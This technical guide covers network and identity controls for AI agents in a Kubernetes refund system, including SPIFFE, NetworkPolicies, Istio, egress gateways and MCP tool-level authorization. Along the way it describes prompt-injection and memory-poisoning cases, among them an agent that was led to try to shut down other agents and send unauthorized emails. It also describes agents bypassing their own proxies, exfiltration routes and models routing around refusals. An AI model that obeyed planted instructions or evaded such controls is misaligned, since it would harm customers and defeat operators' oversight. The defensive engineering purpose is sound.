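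Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent, but this leaves open whether four copies count as one agent or four. For the refund company, 600 certificates a day would be hard to justify when three policy entries serve the same purpose. The ticket number can go into a signed token or the log instead.

 

### When two agents share an account

Kubernetes runs a program under a service account called `default` unless someone specifies another. Suppose the billing and mail agents both run under `default` in the `refunds` namespace. SPIRE finds the same namespace and service account for each, so a registration entry for that account gives both the name `spiffe://shop.example/ns/refunds/sa/default`.

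The proxies see one caller, so the company has to allow that caller `get_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_reply`, or one of the agents stops working. Each agent then holds the union of both declarations. The number of permitted pairs rises from five to eight, and would reach 15 if the intake agent shared the account too. The mail agent can now issue refunds, and the log doesn't show which agent issued one:

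```
10:42:07 caller=spiffe://shop.example/ns/refunds/sa/default
         tool=issue_refund order=A-1042 decision=allow
```

If the billing and mail agents share a service account, an investigator might spend days on the billing agent's prompt when the planted text was in a message to the mail agent. Giving each agent its own account fixes this and takes almost no effort. The company also has to restrict who can deploy programs in the `refunds` namespace, because anyone who can do so can usually run a program under the `billing` account.

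Sub-agents cause the same problem. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from the parent. One participant asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of a private key. In a sidecar mesh, agents in the same pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together) don't need to copy the key, because the proxy uses it for every connection that leaves the pod.

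### Is SPIFFE too slow for short-lived agents?

In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) proposes a separate identity protocol for agents and argues that SPIFFE fits them poorly. SPIRE needs its own servers and certificate authority, and issuing certificates takes too long for agents that exist for a single task. A SPIFFE identity used for an MCP call also does not map to the agent's A2A card. Prakash accepts that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees than AIP for stable services inside Kubernetes.

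The objection about speed includes no figure for how long issuance takes, and its strength depends on whether the company names each agent or each ticket. SPIRE's helper obtains certificates before programs ask for them, so a new copy of the billing agent can collect one that is already on the node. A new name for each ticket would need a new registration entry and a new signature.

Red Hat avoids this by putting shorter-lived information in tokens. SPIRE certificates identify the services, while a signed token identifies the user and the agent acting for that user. The receiving service checks both, so an attacker with a stolen token also needs a valid certificate. The exchange that issues the tokens also records delegation.

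A platform can also create certificates as quickly as it creates agents. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that starts a separate agent instance for each user and task. When a message arrives, the platform requests a certificate from OpenZiti, which provides an encrypted network on top of the existing one, and starts the agent in its own pod. It stops the pod and deletes the identity after an idle period, five minutes by default. Policies limit each agent to the services it needs.

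Agyn shows that per-instance certificates are practical to build, but Benkovich and Valkov don't report issuance times or attack tests. The agent's files and conversation history survive the shutdown, and the next instance receives them under a new identity. An instruction planted in those files could therefore outlast the certificate of the agent that saved it.

The mapping between MCP and A2A is less of a problem inside one mesh, because both protocols can run over HTTP through the same sidecars and the receiving proxy gets the same SPIFFE ID either way. Kagenti can also attach a SPIFFE identity to an agent's card, according to Red Hat. The problem is greater when a request leaves the company, because the other side may not trust `shop.example`. AIP's tokens work across both protocols and can record a chain of delegation. For short-lived agents, AIP can use a public key itself as the name,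 which needs no registry but doesn't show what program holds the key.

### Where the IETF drafts stand

Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, want to reuse existing standards. Their draft treats agents as workloads and combines SPIFFE, OAuth and the work of WIMSE, an IETF group on workload identity. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, calls the problem an "assembly gap" because the necessary standards mostly exist already.

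Several participants supported the draft at the July meeting, though one objected that it conflated definitions and another wanted to separate agents from workloads. The WIMSE group has since adopted it. By September 9, 2026, the group's version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced the original, according to the status page for Kasselman and colleagues' draft. The group now develops the text, which is still a draft and can change.

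Some of the formats it relies on are unfinished too. In July the WIMSE credentials draft was still being revised to address comments from its last call, the group's final review. A draft on signed HTTP requests was in last call in early September, according to messages on the IETF mailing list. A company building now can rely on SPIFFE certificates and mutual TLS, but should expect changes if it adopts the newer tokens.

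Individual proposals have less standing. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) proposes independent identities for agents, and Prakash says its credential binds an agent to its owner. The draft's February revision was set to expire on September 1. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an August draft from Anthropic, addresses platforms that host many agents per customer. An outside service would trust the platform's issuer once, and the platform could then create agents without registering each one with that service.

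### What a valid certificate leaves open

SPIFFE verifies the machine and how a program came to run on it, according to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*. With the two selectors above, any program in the `refunds` namespace under the `billing` account gets the billing agent's certificate. A developer could replace the agent's code, prompt or language model without changing its name.

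The company can add the approved container image to the selectors. If it also stores the prompt in the image and identifies the image by its cryptographic hash, a changed prompt produces a different hash, and SPIRE withholds the certificate until someone updates the registration. This check doesn't detect changes to a prompt that the agent downloads after starting, or to a model that another company hosts and updates.

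Stronger checks also cover the machine the agent runs on. Segat describes an experimental plugin that lets SPIRE issue identities on a node only if Keylime finds the node intact. Keylime uses a security chip to check a machine's software. But the result of that check can become outdated while the certificate is still valid.

### Checking the tool server at the moment of the call

The same gap exists on the server's side. The billing agent may have permission to use the payments server, but someone could replace the server's software after the agent gets that permission. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an attested capability lease, a short-lived permission to make a limited call to a tool server whose state a verifier has recently checked.

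For a refund, the software that runs the agent first sets the limits of the call, such as the tool, the order and the maximum amount. A verifier then examines evidence about the payments server and signs the result. A lease issuer combines the signed result with the caller's existing OAuth permission, the caller's key and the limits. Low-risk reads can skip these steps if policy allows.

A gate directly in front of the tool enforces the lease. It checks the access token, the lease and the caller's key, then confirms that the verifier's result is recent and belongs to this server. It also rejects reused leases and requests outside the limits. The gate can be a sidecar or a mesh filter, but it works only if there is no other route to the tool.

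Ding and colleagues tested the design with 190 simulated attacks, removing one part at a time:

| Part removed | Attacks blocked | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 (100%) | Nothing |
| Proof of the caller's key | 170 (89.47%) | Replayed tokens, leases moved to another client |
| Freshness checks | 170 (89.47%) | Servers changed after the check, old results |
| Attestation and server matching | 160 (84.21%) | Compromised, substituted or mismatched servers |
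| Limits on downstream services | 160 (84.21%) | Undeclared proxies, access to internal metadata |
| Receipts for completed calls | 150 (78.95%) | Missing, forged or mismatched receipts |

The configuration that blocked 84.21% of attacks omitted both attestation and the check that the lease matches the server, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of attestation. It also doesn't mean that attestation would stop about 16% of real attacks. The researchers ran each of the 19 scenarios ten times, so the 30 missed attacks correspond to three scenarios, and a different selection of scenarios would have produced a different percentage. The table is better evidence of which check stops which attack.

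The timing test is more informative for anyone relying on hourly certificates. When the gate accepted check results up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every simulated attack that changed the server between the check and the call. At 500 milliseconds it blocked 60%, and at five seconds it blocked none. The exact percentages depend on the simulated delays, but a check made when a certificate was issued could be an hour old by the time of the call.

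In a separate test with six kinds of misuse by agents, most of the protection came from examining the request. Rules about tools, arguments and the order of calls blocked 83.33% of attacks without any attestation, while checking the server only at connection time blocked none. The full design blocked every attack.

The main experiments used simulated attestation. The design does not address prompt injection, so a billing agent misled by a ticket could still obtain a valid lease for the wrong refund.

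## Closing network paths by default and opening the declared ones

With certificates in place, a proxy can recognize the billing agent, but the refund company's network still carries every connection any program tries to make. Closing the network requires two sets of rules, one in the cluster's network and one in the mesh. Both start from default deny, which refuses every connection that no rule allows. The team then opens the declared connections one at a time.

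### Rules by address and port

Kubernetes has its own kind of network rule, called a NetworkPolicy. It selects pods by their labels, which are tags that someone attaches when deploying a pod, and lists the pods, namespaces or address ranges they may exchange traffic with, and on which ports. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a namespace without any policies allows all traffic in and out. This policy closes the refund system's namespace:

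```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: { name: default-deny-all, namespace: refunds }
spec:
  podSelector: {}          # every pod in the namespace
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
```

The agents can now reach almost nothing, not even the cluster's DNS server, which turns names into addresses, so the team has to reopen DNS before anything else works. The next policy lets the billing agent connect to its two tool servers:

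```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata: { name: billing-out, namespace: refunds }
spec:
  podSelector: { matchLabels: { app: billing } }
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
    - to:
        - podSelector: { matchLabels: { app: orders } }
        - podSelector: { matchLabels: { app: payments } }
      ports: [{ protocol: TCP, port: 8443 }]
```

This opens only the billing agent's side. The orders and payments servers each need a matching rule for incoming traffic, because Kubernetes blocks a connection unless both ends allow it.

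NetworkPolicies can only add access. If one policy lets billing reach two servers and another lets every pod reach everything, Kubernetes applies both, and no third policy can remove the extra access. An "allow all" policy left over from a debugging session therefore cancels the default deny without producing an error.

The rules also have no effect unless the cluster's network plugin supports them. Even if it does, a pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while, and some plugins leave existing connections open after a policy changes. The team should test that a forbidden connection fails before relying on the rules.

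### Rules by identity

A label is weak evidence of who is calling, since anyone who can deploy a pod in the `refunds` namespace can label it `app: billing`. The mesh checks the name in the caller's certificate instead. In Istio, the first policy below denies everything in the namespace, and the second admits the billing agent to the payments server:

```yaml
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: AuthorizationPolicy
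metadata: { name: allow-nothing, namespace: refunds }
spec: {}
---
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: AuthorizationPolicy
metadata: { name: payments-callers, namespace: refunds }
spec:
  selector: { matchLabels: { app: payments } }
  action: ALLOW
  rules:
    - from:
        - source:
            principals: ["shop.example/ns/refunds/sa/billing"]
```

The proxy in front of the payments server now refuses the mail agent. It also refuses a pod with a copied label, unless that pod runs under the `billing` service account.

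If the team forgets a rule under default deny, a legitimate request fails and someone complains, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden connections may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Istio's *Security Best Practices* recommends default deny for this reason. It also warns that the proxies' initial permissive mode weakens default deny by accepting unencrypted traffic as well as mutual TLS. This mode helps during migration, but operators should switch to strict mode afterwards. In ambient mode, waypoint proxies need their own default-deny policy.

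### What the four open connections allow

The declaration needs four of the 12 possible connections between agents and tool servers.

| Connection | Tools it opens | Tools the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intake to tickets | 6 | 2 |
| Billing to orders | 6 | 1 |
| Billing to payments | 6 | 1 |
| Mail agent to mail server | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 5 |

The number of reachable agent-tool pairs falls from 72 to 24. The mail agent can no longer issue refunds, and the intake agent can't read order histories. In 19 of the remaining 24 pairs, the agent doesn't need the tool. For example, if the payments server has a tool for correcting balances by hand, the billing agent can still call it.

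The company could tighten this without a new kind of rule by moving `issue_refund` to its own server, because connecting to a server gives an agent access only to that server's tools. But this means running more servers, and a rule on tool names achieves the same result with less work.

The agents also hand work to each other, so the team opens a connection from intake to billing and another from billing to the mail agent. Neither connection adds an agent-tool pair, but each lets one agent influence another.

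### Whether an agent can get around its own proxy

The payments server's sidecar runs in the server's pod, where the billing agent can't tamper with it. The billing agent's own sidecar is less secure because it shares a pod with the agent. Istio calls the security boundary between an application and its sidecar "minimal". The application may be able to delete the rules that redirect its traffic, or replace the proxy, and then connect directly to the outside. The sidecar doesn't capture UDP traffic at all. Istio's security boundary only prevents a client from bypassing another pod's sidecar.

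A conventional refund service would rarely rewrite its own network settings, but an agent with a shell might do so if its container has the necessary privileges. It might be following a planted instruction or trying to fix a connection error.

Sidecar capture is therefore not a security boundary for outbound traffic. The company can still safely control calls between its own services this way, because the receiving proxy checks them. Calls to the outside have no receiving proxy, so the company has to supply one. Istio recommends an egress gateway, a shared proxy through which outside traffic leaves, together with a NetworkPolicy that blocks every other exit. Istio's `REGISTRY_ONLY` setting makes sidecars refuse undeclared hosts, but Istio documents it as best-effort and warns against treating it as a security policy.

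Istio's *Egress Gateways* includes a short test of the combination, using a pod with no sidecar. The pod can initially load a page from CNN's website. The operator then applies a NetworkPolicy that allows traffic only to DNS, the Istio control plane and the gateway, and the same request times out. The request works again once the operator adds a sidecar and routes the traffic to the gateway.

The NetworkPolicy and the mesh are both necessary. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* (version 1.36) lists forcing traffic inside the cluster through a common gateway among the things a NetworkPolicy can't do. The policy only blocks the other exits, so the mesh has to route traffic to the gateway.

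### Allowing outside hosts for each agent

All three agents need a language model outside the cluster, so the company can't simply block the internet. In 2026, AI laboratories' agents reached real outside systems from test environments, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and, for Anthropic's models, Anadolu Agency (2026). The company should choose the outside hosts for each agent as carefully as its tools. An addition to the declaration might look like this:

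```yaml
egress:
  agents:
    intake:   [models.example]
    billing:  [models.example]
    mail:     [models.example]
  tool_servers:
    payments: [cards.example]
    mail:     [delivery.example]
    tickets:  []
    orders:   []
```

The tool servers belong on the list because they can send data out on an agent's behalf. If an agent uses a tool server that another company runs, that server's host goes on the agent's own line.

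A NetworkPolicy is a poor tool for this list because it can match outside services only by IP address, and large providers change their addresses often. A gateway can match services by domain name. The agent's sidecar connects to the gateway with the agent's certificate, so the gateway can also identify the agent. Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters* describes limiting outside connections by the source application's identity, its namespace and the destination domain.

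Per-agent lists can also restrict agents to different model providers. In *Agents, MCP, and Kubernetes, Part 2*, Ramhit and Khvastunov describe a code-review system in which one agent can reach only OpenAI's API, another can reach only Anthropic's, and each MCP server can reach only one outside service. If someone steals the first agent's key, they can't use it from the other agents, because those agents have no route to OpenAI.

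The system uses Istio's ambient mode, in which the ztunnel proxy runs outside the agent's pod and is harder to tamper with. Ramhit and Khvastunov, who write for the vendor Mirantis, say ztunnel enforces the outbound rules on the machine where the agent runs. This seems to conflict with Istio's statement that authorization policies control inbound traffic only. A team that copies the example should check that a request to a forbidden host fails.

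### Data can leave through a permitted host

An allowlist names hosts, and some hosts serve millions of unrelated accounts. If the intake agent may use GitHub's API to report software bugs, a malicious ticket could supply an access token for the attacker's account and persuade the agent to save customer records there. A gateway that forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it can identify only the agent and the host, both of which are approved. Allowing a model provider creates the same risk, because the attacker can open an account there too.

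DNS is another way to send arbitrary data out of the cluster. A program can put data into the name it looks up, and an ordinary DNS server will pass the query to whoever runs that domain. The cluster's DNS server should therefore answer only for names on the allowlist.

The company can limit what an agent can do on a broad host by putting a tool server in front of it. The intake agent would then call `create_bug_report`, which writes to one repository, and would have no direct route to GitHub. An attacker might still get data into a bug report, but it would land in the company's repository. This doesn't work for every outbound path. The mail agent has to write to customers, and an attacker may be one of them, so `send_reply` can send data to an attacker even when every network rule works as intended.

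### Keeping API keys away from the agent

Outside services usually identify their customers by an API key. A credential proxy holds these keys and adds them to each request after it leaves the agent. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design built around such a proxy for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives them shell access.

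An audit on March 11, 2026 found four high-severity problems on three of the nine machines. One machine's shell startup file contained 12 credentials, including a GitHub token and keys for a model service. That machine and a second one each had a configuration file that was full of credentials and readable by any program on the machine. A third machine had a model-service key in its startup file. The AI agent that ran the audit had access to all nine machines and fixed the four problems the same day. Four medium-severity findings about scattered credential files stayed open.

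Maiti's design has four layers:

1. gVisor, a sandbox, places a small kernel of its own between the agent's container and the machine, so malicious commands stay inside the container.
2. The credential proxy runs as a second container in the agent's pod and holds the keys.
3. A NetworkPolicy limits each type of agent to a few hosts. Research agents, for example, may reach Anthropic, GitHub and the project tracker Linear.
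4. The framework attaches verified sender details to each message and marks outside text as untrusted. This layer depends on the model's cooperation, and Maiti calls it the most brittle.

When an agent needs its language model, it sends a request to a local address, `localhost:8443`, without an API key. The proxy checks the request's destination and size, and how many requests the agent has already sent. It then adds the key, forwards the request to Anthropic and returns the answer. An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere after the company shuts the agent down.

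The second and third layers, as arranged, leave a gap because the credential proxy shares a pod with the agent. A NetworkPolicy applies to a whole pod, so a rule that lets the proxy reach Anthropic also lets the agent's container reach it. The agent doesn't have the company's key, but it could connect directly with a key that an attacker planted in a ticket. Running the proxy in its own pod fixes this. The company can then allow only that pod to reach Anthropic, and the proxy can overwrite any key the agent supplies.

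Maiti's allowlists also permit more than they appear to. He argues that an agent can't send data to arbitrary webhook addresses, but the operations agents are allowed to reach `hooks.slack.com`, which receives messages for every company that uses Slack.

The evidence for the design is thin. Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds when opening a connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for an answer from the model, and slows sequential file reads by about 20 to 40 percent. The Kubernetes design, including the credential proxy, was still the "current migration target", so the audit is evidence of how keys leak without a proxy, but not of how well the proxy works. The abstract mentions a 90-day deployment and protection against all eleven attack patterns from an earlier study, but the dated stages cover about five weeks and the body of the paper counts nine patterns. Maiti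 bases that count on matching defenses to attacks, and he reports no attack trials.

The idea is still sound, and the refund system already uses part of it. The payments server holds the card processor key, and the billing agent only calls `issue_refund`. The only outside key left to protect is the language model key.

### Google's Agent Gateway

Google sells many of these controls as a single product, Agent Gateway. In outbound mode, the gateway receives all requests from agents that an operator has configured to use it. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the destination must by default be in a registry of approved agents, tools and servers, and the calling agent, which the gateway recognizes by its SPIFFE ID, must have a grant for that destination. A separate Google service, Identity-Aware Proxy, decides whether to allow the request (NIST's "policy decision point"), and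 the gateway enforces the decision (the "policy enforcement point").

The exercise in Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP* shows how this works for an agent that answers questions from public statistics. The operator first runs the gateway in a mode that records decisions without blocking anything. The log shows that, besides the statistics server, the agent contacts its language model, a service that collects performance data, and another that manages cloud projects. The operator grants access to each of these and then turns on enforcement.

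The gateway can also read the tool name in an MCP request. In the exercise, the agent is allowed to search for available statistics but not to retrieve the values. When a user asks it to compare diabetes levels in Peru and Slovakia, the search succeeds, but the gateway rejects the retrieval call with a 403 error, so the user gets an incomplete reply.

The exercise stores the agent's API key for the statistics server in an environment variable, which the agent's code can read. An attacker could copy the key and use it from another computer, outside the gateway's control. A company that adopts the gateway still has to decide where to store its keys.

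Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls*, listed the gateway among the platform's generally available features in July. That version covers agents on Google's managed services. The product is less mature for companies that run their own Kubernetes clusters, as the refund company does. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), a version for Google's Kubernetes service entered preview in two regions on November 12. A version for clusters elsewhere entered limited preview on November 11, and companies have to request access. It works through local proxies and a company's existing mesh.

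### Traffic that never reaches a proxy

Network rules can't control an action that stays inside the agent's pod or passes through a disk.

| Path | Example in the refund system | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inside the agent's container | A script that opens ticket attachments | Moving the tool to its own service |
| Code that the model writes | A program that searches the container for files | A sandbox that holds no secrets |
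| Memory | Notes that the intake agent saves and rereads next week | Clearing the notes after each ticket |
| Shared storage | A folder that intake and billing both use | Separate folders, or read-only access |
| Local connections | A database in the agent's own pod | Keeping other services out of the pod |

Tools often run inside the agent's container because MCP lets an agent start a tool server as a local program and exchange messages with it directly. The agent can then call any of that server's tools without sending a network request. Turning the program into a separate service puts a proxy in front of it but adds another service to run.

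The network rules also apply when code that the model wrote opens a connection, but the connection carries the agent's identity. The proxy therefore can't distinguish the agent's reviewed code from a script the model just wrote, so the declaration has to be narrow enough for both.

A Kubernetes NetworkPolicy can't block traffic within a pod, or between a pod and the machine it runs on, so any service listening on that machine needs its own access check.

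An attack can persist in an agent's memory from one day to the next. OpenClaw agents read several instruction files at every step and can edit those files. In one case Maiti recounts from the earlier study, an outsider persuaded an agent to link its memory to an online document that the outsider could change. Later edits to the document led the agent to try to shut down other agents and to send unauthorized emails. An egress gateway could have blocked the document's host, but only if the agent had no other use for that host.

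Data passed through shared storage does not go through a gateway. If the intake agent saves a malicious ticket to a folder that the billing agent also reads, the text reaches the billing agent even when every network connection between the two is closed.

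## Allowing individual tools at the proxy

The network rules leave 24 agent-tool pairs open, and the refund system needs only five of them. To close the other 19, a proxy has to identify the tool each request would use. The MCP message contains that information, but none of the rules so far use its contents.

### One request, step by step

Istio's sidecars and waypoints normally run Envoy, an open-source proxy. Avlasov and Hughberg (2026), in *Envoy*, describe how it can limit an agent that sorts bug reports to a few read-only tools on GitHub's MCP server. A refund would go through the same steps:

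1. The proxy in front of the payments server ends the mutual TLS connection and reads the billing agent's SPIFFE ID from the certificate.
2. The proxy decrypts the request and collects its body. It may need the whole body, because the tool name can come at the end of the JSON.
3. It parses the body as an MCP message and extracts the method, `tools/call`, and the tool, `issue_refund`.
4. It compares the caller, method and tool with its rules.
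5. It forwards the call to the payments server if the rules allow it, and returns an error if they don't.

Proxies usually pass a body along without storing it, so the second step uses extra memory. Envoy limits how much it will hold for each request. A team should test that the proxy rejects a body above the limit instead of forwarding it unread. The team should also test a body with two `name` fields, because the proxy and the server parse the message separately and might select different tools.

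The proxy could skip the parsing and rely on the `Mcp-Name` header, leaving the server to reject any mismatch with the body. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the server must do so with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020. In *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, Tigera, which sells network security software, says a proxy can safely refuse a call based on its header but should read the body before allowing a sensitive one.

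Envoy can also replace a bare 403 status with an MCP error with a readable explanation. Without the explanation, an agent might mistake the refusal for a fault and look for another way to do the job, as the models Yang and colleagues tested often did after temporary errors.

### How Envoy's access filter gets the tool name

Envoy sends each request through a chain of filters. One of them, the RBAC (role-based access control) filter, allows or refuses requests, but it doesn't parse MCP. Envoy's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a separate filter that runs first and parses the message. It attaches the message's `method`, `id` and `params` to the request as metadata, which later filters can read. This RBAC rule for the billing agent adapts Envoy's example:

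```yaml
billing-refunds:
  permissions:
    - and_rules:
        rules:
          - sourced_metadata:
              metadata_matcher:
                filter: envoy.filters.http.mcp
                path: [{ key: method }]
                value: { string_match: { exact: tools/call } }
          - sourced_metadata:
              metadata_matcher:
                filter: envoy.filters.http.mcp
                path: [{ key: params }, { key: name }]
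                value: { string_match: { exact: issue_refund } }
  principals:
    - authenticated:
        principal_name:
          exact: spiffe://shop.example/ns/refunds/sa/billing
```

The original example ends with `any: true` instead of a name, so a team that copies it unchanged gives every caller the same tools. The order of the filters also matters, because if the RBAC filter ran first, it would find no metadata and the proxy would refuse every refund. A rule that forbids a tool would fail more dangerously, because it would never match and the call would go through.

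Envoy can also send the metadata and the caller's SPIFFE ID to an external authorization service for policies that RBAC rules can't express. The MCP filter is still "actively under development", so a team should repeat its tests after each upgrade.

### Rules in agentgateway

agentgateway is a newer open-source proxy that parses MCP itself. Its creator, Solo.io, first tried to build the same functions on top of Envoy, according to *Context-aware Security for Agentic AI Gateways*. Solo.io concluded that this wouldn't work for AI traffic, although Envoy has since gained its own MCP filter.

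Operators write agentgateway's rules in CEL (Common Expression Language), a small language for conditions that are either true or false. Two rules cover the billing agent:

```yaml
mcpAuthorization:
  rules:
    - allow: |
        jwt.sub == "billing" &&
        mcp.tool.target == "payments" &&
        mcp.tool.name == "issue_refund"
    - allow: |
        jwt.sub == "billing" &&
        mcp.tool.target == "orders" &&
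        mcp.tool.name == "get_order"
```

Here `jwt.sub` is the caller's name in a signed token, `mcp.tool.target` is the tool server, and `mcp.tool.name` is the tool. The rule has to name the server because two servers behind one gateway may each have a tool with the same name. agentgateway compiles the expressions when it loads the configuration, so it catches syntax errors immediately, but not misspelled tool names, because an expression with a misspelled name is still valid and just never matches.

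According to *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway* (Jausovec, 2026), the gateway refuses a request if any `deny` rule matches or any `require` rule is false. If the policy has `allow` rules, at least one must also match. A policy without rules allows everything, and one with only `deny` rules allows every tool it doesn't name, including tools the server adds later.

A deny-only policy also behaves differently between versions. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, a bug used to make such a policy refuse all tools. After the fix, it refuses only the tools it names, so an upgrade could allow tools that the bug had blocked. Explicit `allow` rules avoid both problems.

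These rules can't access a tool's arguments, according to agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, so a limit on the refund amount needs a separate check. The rules on that page identify callers by their tokens, which an attacker could copy, so the gateway should also require mutual TLS.

### A Kubernetes rule for the billing agent

Kube Agentic Networking, a project of the Kubernetes networking group, is developing a common format for tool rules called XAccessPolicy. A controller translates each policy into settings for Envoy. This one lets the billing agent issue refunds:

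```yaml
apiVersion: agentic.networking.x-k8s.io/v1alpha1
kind: XAccessPolicy
metadata: { name: payments-tools, namespace: refunds }
spec:
  targetRefs:
    - group: agentic.networking.x-k8s.io
      kind: XBackend
      name: payments
  action: Allow
  rules:
    - name: billing-refunds
      source:
        type: ServiceAccount
        serviceAccount: { name: billing, namespace: refunds }
      authorization:
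        type: Inline
        mcp:
          mcpBaseProtocolMethodsOption: MATCH_BASE_PROTOCOL_METHODS
          methods:
            - name: tools/call
              params: ["issue_refund"]
```

The first three lines give the format version, the object type, and the policy's name and namespace. The table explains the rest, using the definitions in Kube Agentic Networking's *API Reference*.

| Field | Meaning here | Effect of leaving it out |
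|---|---|---|
| `targetRefs` | The server to protect; an `XBackend` object describes an MCP server | Kubernetes rejects the policy |
| `action` | Allow requests that match a rule; the alternative, `ExternalAuth`, asks another service | Kubernetes rejects the policy |
| `rules` | The list of permissions, each with a name | The policy matches every request |
| `source` | The service account in the caller's certificate | Any caller matches |
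| `authorization` | The conditions, written in the policy itself (`Inline`) or as a CEL expression | Any request from this caller matches |
| `methods` | The MCP operation, `tools/call` | Any MCP operation matches |
| `params` | The names of the permitted tools | Any tool matches |
| `mcpBaseProtocolMethodsOption` | Also match basic operations such as `tools/list` | The rule skips these operations |

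Leaving something out of a policy usually widens access. Deleting the last name from `params` to take away an agent's only tool may give it all six. In the format's older version, which Kubernetes still accepts, an empty tool list denied every tool, so converting a policy to the newer version can change its meaning.

A request has to satisfy every XAccessPolicy that applies to it, whereas NetworkPolicies can only add access. If another team adds a second policy that lets a reporting agent call `get_refund_status` on the payments server, billing's refunds will fail the new policy and the reporting agent's calls will fail the old one. The company should keep all rules for a server in one policy, which can hold up to ten.

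The refund system needs four policies, one for each server. Together they allow only the 5 declared pairs out of the original 72.

The count is correct only if the agents can't bypass the proxy. In the project's prototype, the tool rules run in a shared gateway, which ends the agent's connection and opens a new one to the server. The payments server's own access rule should therefore admit the gateway instead of the billing agent. If the old rule stays in place, the agent can connect to the server directly and call all six tools.

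### Why XAccessPolicy isn't ready for production

In August 2026, Kube Agentic Networking's *Tool Authorization in Agentic Networking* warned readers "Do NOT use in production" and called the format provisional. Kube Agentic Networking's *Agentic Networking Quickstart* demonstrates a prototype with an agent that may add two numbers but may not call a tool that repeats text. When the operator swaps the two tools in the policy, the proxy applies the new rules without a restart.

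The prototype has several limits:

- It doesn't filter tool lists. By default, an agent can call `tools/list` and see every tool on a server, so the billing agent would see 12 tools and be able to use two.
- It checks the wrong field for resources, the documents and data that MCP servers offer alongside tools. A request to read a resource identifies it by `uri`, but the prototype compares the policy with `name`. The refund system's five permissions all concern tools, so this doesn't affect them.
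- It returns refusals with HTTP status 200, normally a sign of success, to work around a problem in MCP's software libraries. A dashboard that counts status codes would miss them.
- A policy can list at most ten tool names per method, and each name can have at most 20 characters. `issue_refund` fits, but `get-structured-content`, a tool on MCP's own test server, is two characters too long.

By November 18, 2026, the reference included the setting for basic operations shown in the last row of the table, with "skip" as its default. This default suggests that an agent can no longer list tools unless its policy allows it, but the description is ambiguous. The example above sets the option explicitly so that it doesn't depend on the default. The mismatch between `uri` and `name` remained.

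The November reference also requires support only for policies that target a whole gateway, so a policy for a single server, like the one above, may not work with every proxy that adopts the format. In a policy for a whole gateway, a rule that names only the tool couldn't distinguish between the tickets and mail servers if both had a tool called `send_reply`. Kube Agentic Networking's *Allow AccessPolicy to Target Gateway Objects* leaves this problem to a later proposal.

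CEL expressions in these policies aren't portable either. According to Kube Agentic Networking's *Dynamic Auth*, Envoy's `request.path` includes the part of a web address after the question mark, but agentgateway's doesn't. A company that switches proxies would have to rewrite and retest such rules.

### What a team can use today

Istio 1.30 introduced agentgateway as an experimental gateway, and Istio 1.31 made it available as a waypoint, so it can now sit in front of a service inside the mesh. As of August 2026, Istio's *Use agentgateway* lists it as off by default. The supported settings on that page cover gateways and traffic routing but don't mention tool rules. Installing agentgateway through Istio therefore doesn't mean Istio will manage permissions for individual tools.

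The open-source agentgateway can also run on Kubernetes outside Istio's integration, where its *Tool access* applies CEL rules to MCP servers. Solo.io's commercial version also lets a single rule combine the service account from the caller's mesh certificate with the tool name. *About agentic mesh* labels this an enterprise feature in alpha.

| Option | Provider | What its tool rules can check | Status |
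|---|---|---|---|
| Envoy's MCP filter | Community | Caller, method and tool | Under active development |
| agentgateway | Community | Token, server and tool | Released |
| XAccessPolicy | Community | Service account, method and tool | Provisional |
| agentgateway through Istio | Community | No tool rules among the supported settings | Off by default |
| Solo Enterprise | Commercial | Mesh identity, server and tool | Alpha |

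A team that already uses Istio with Envoy has a simpler option, because Istio's ordinary access policies can match HTTP headers. These rules could replace the ones in the `payments-callers` policy:

```yaml
rules:
  - from:
      - source:
          principals: ["shop.example/ns/refunds/sa/billing"]
    when:
      - key: request.headers[mcp-method]
        values: ["tools/call"]
      - key: request.headers[mcp-name]
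        values: ["issue_refund"]
  - from:
      - source:
          principals: ["shop.example/ns/refunds/sa/billing"]
    when:
      - key: request.headers[mcp-method]
        values: ["tools/list"]
```

These rules rely on the payments server to reject a request whose header and body don't match. The refund company runs that server, so it can test this by sending a request that names `issue_refund` in the header and another tool in the body. A proxy that parses the body is safer for a server that someone else runs, or one that supports only older versions of MCP.

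### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A proxy that parses MCP can enforce a tool rule at two points. When the billing agent sends `tools/list`, the proxy can remove forbidden tools from the server's response. When the agent sends `tools/call`, the proxy can check the tool again and refuse the call if the tool is forbidden. agentgateway applies the same rules at both points.

Filtering the tool list keeps unneeded descriptions out of the model's input and makes the agent less likely to waste a turn on a call the proxy will refuse. It doesn't prevent calls to tools that aren't on the list. A model can invent a plausible tool name or copy one from a malicious ticket, and code that the model writes can send its own `tools/call` without requesting the list.

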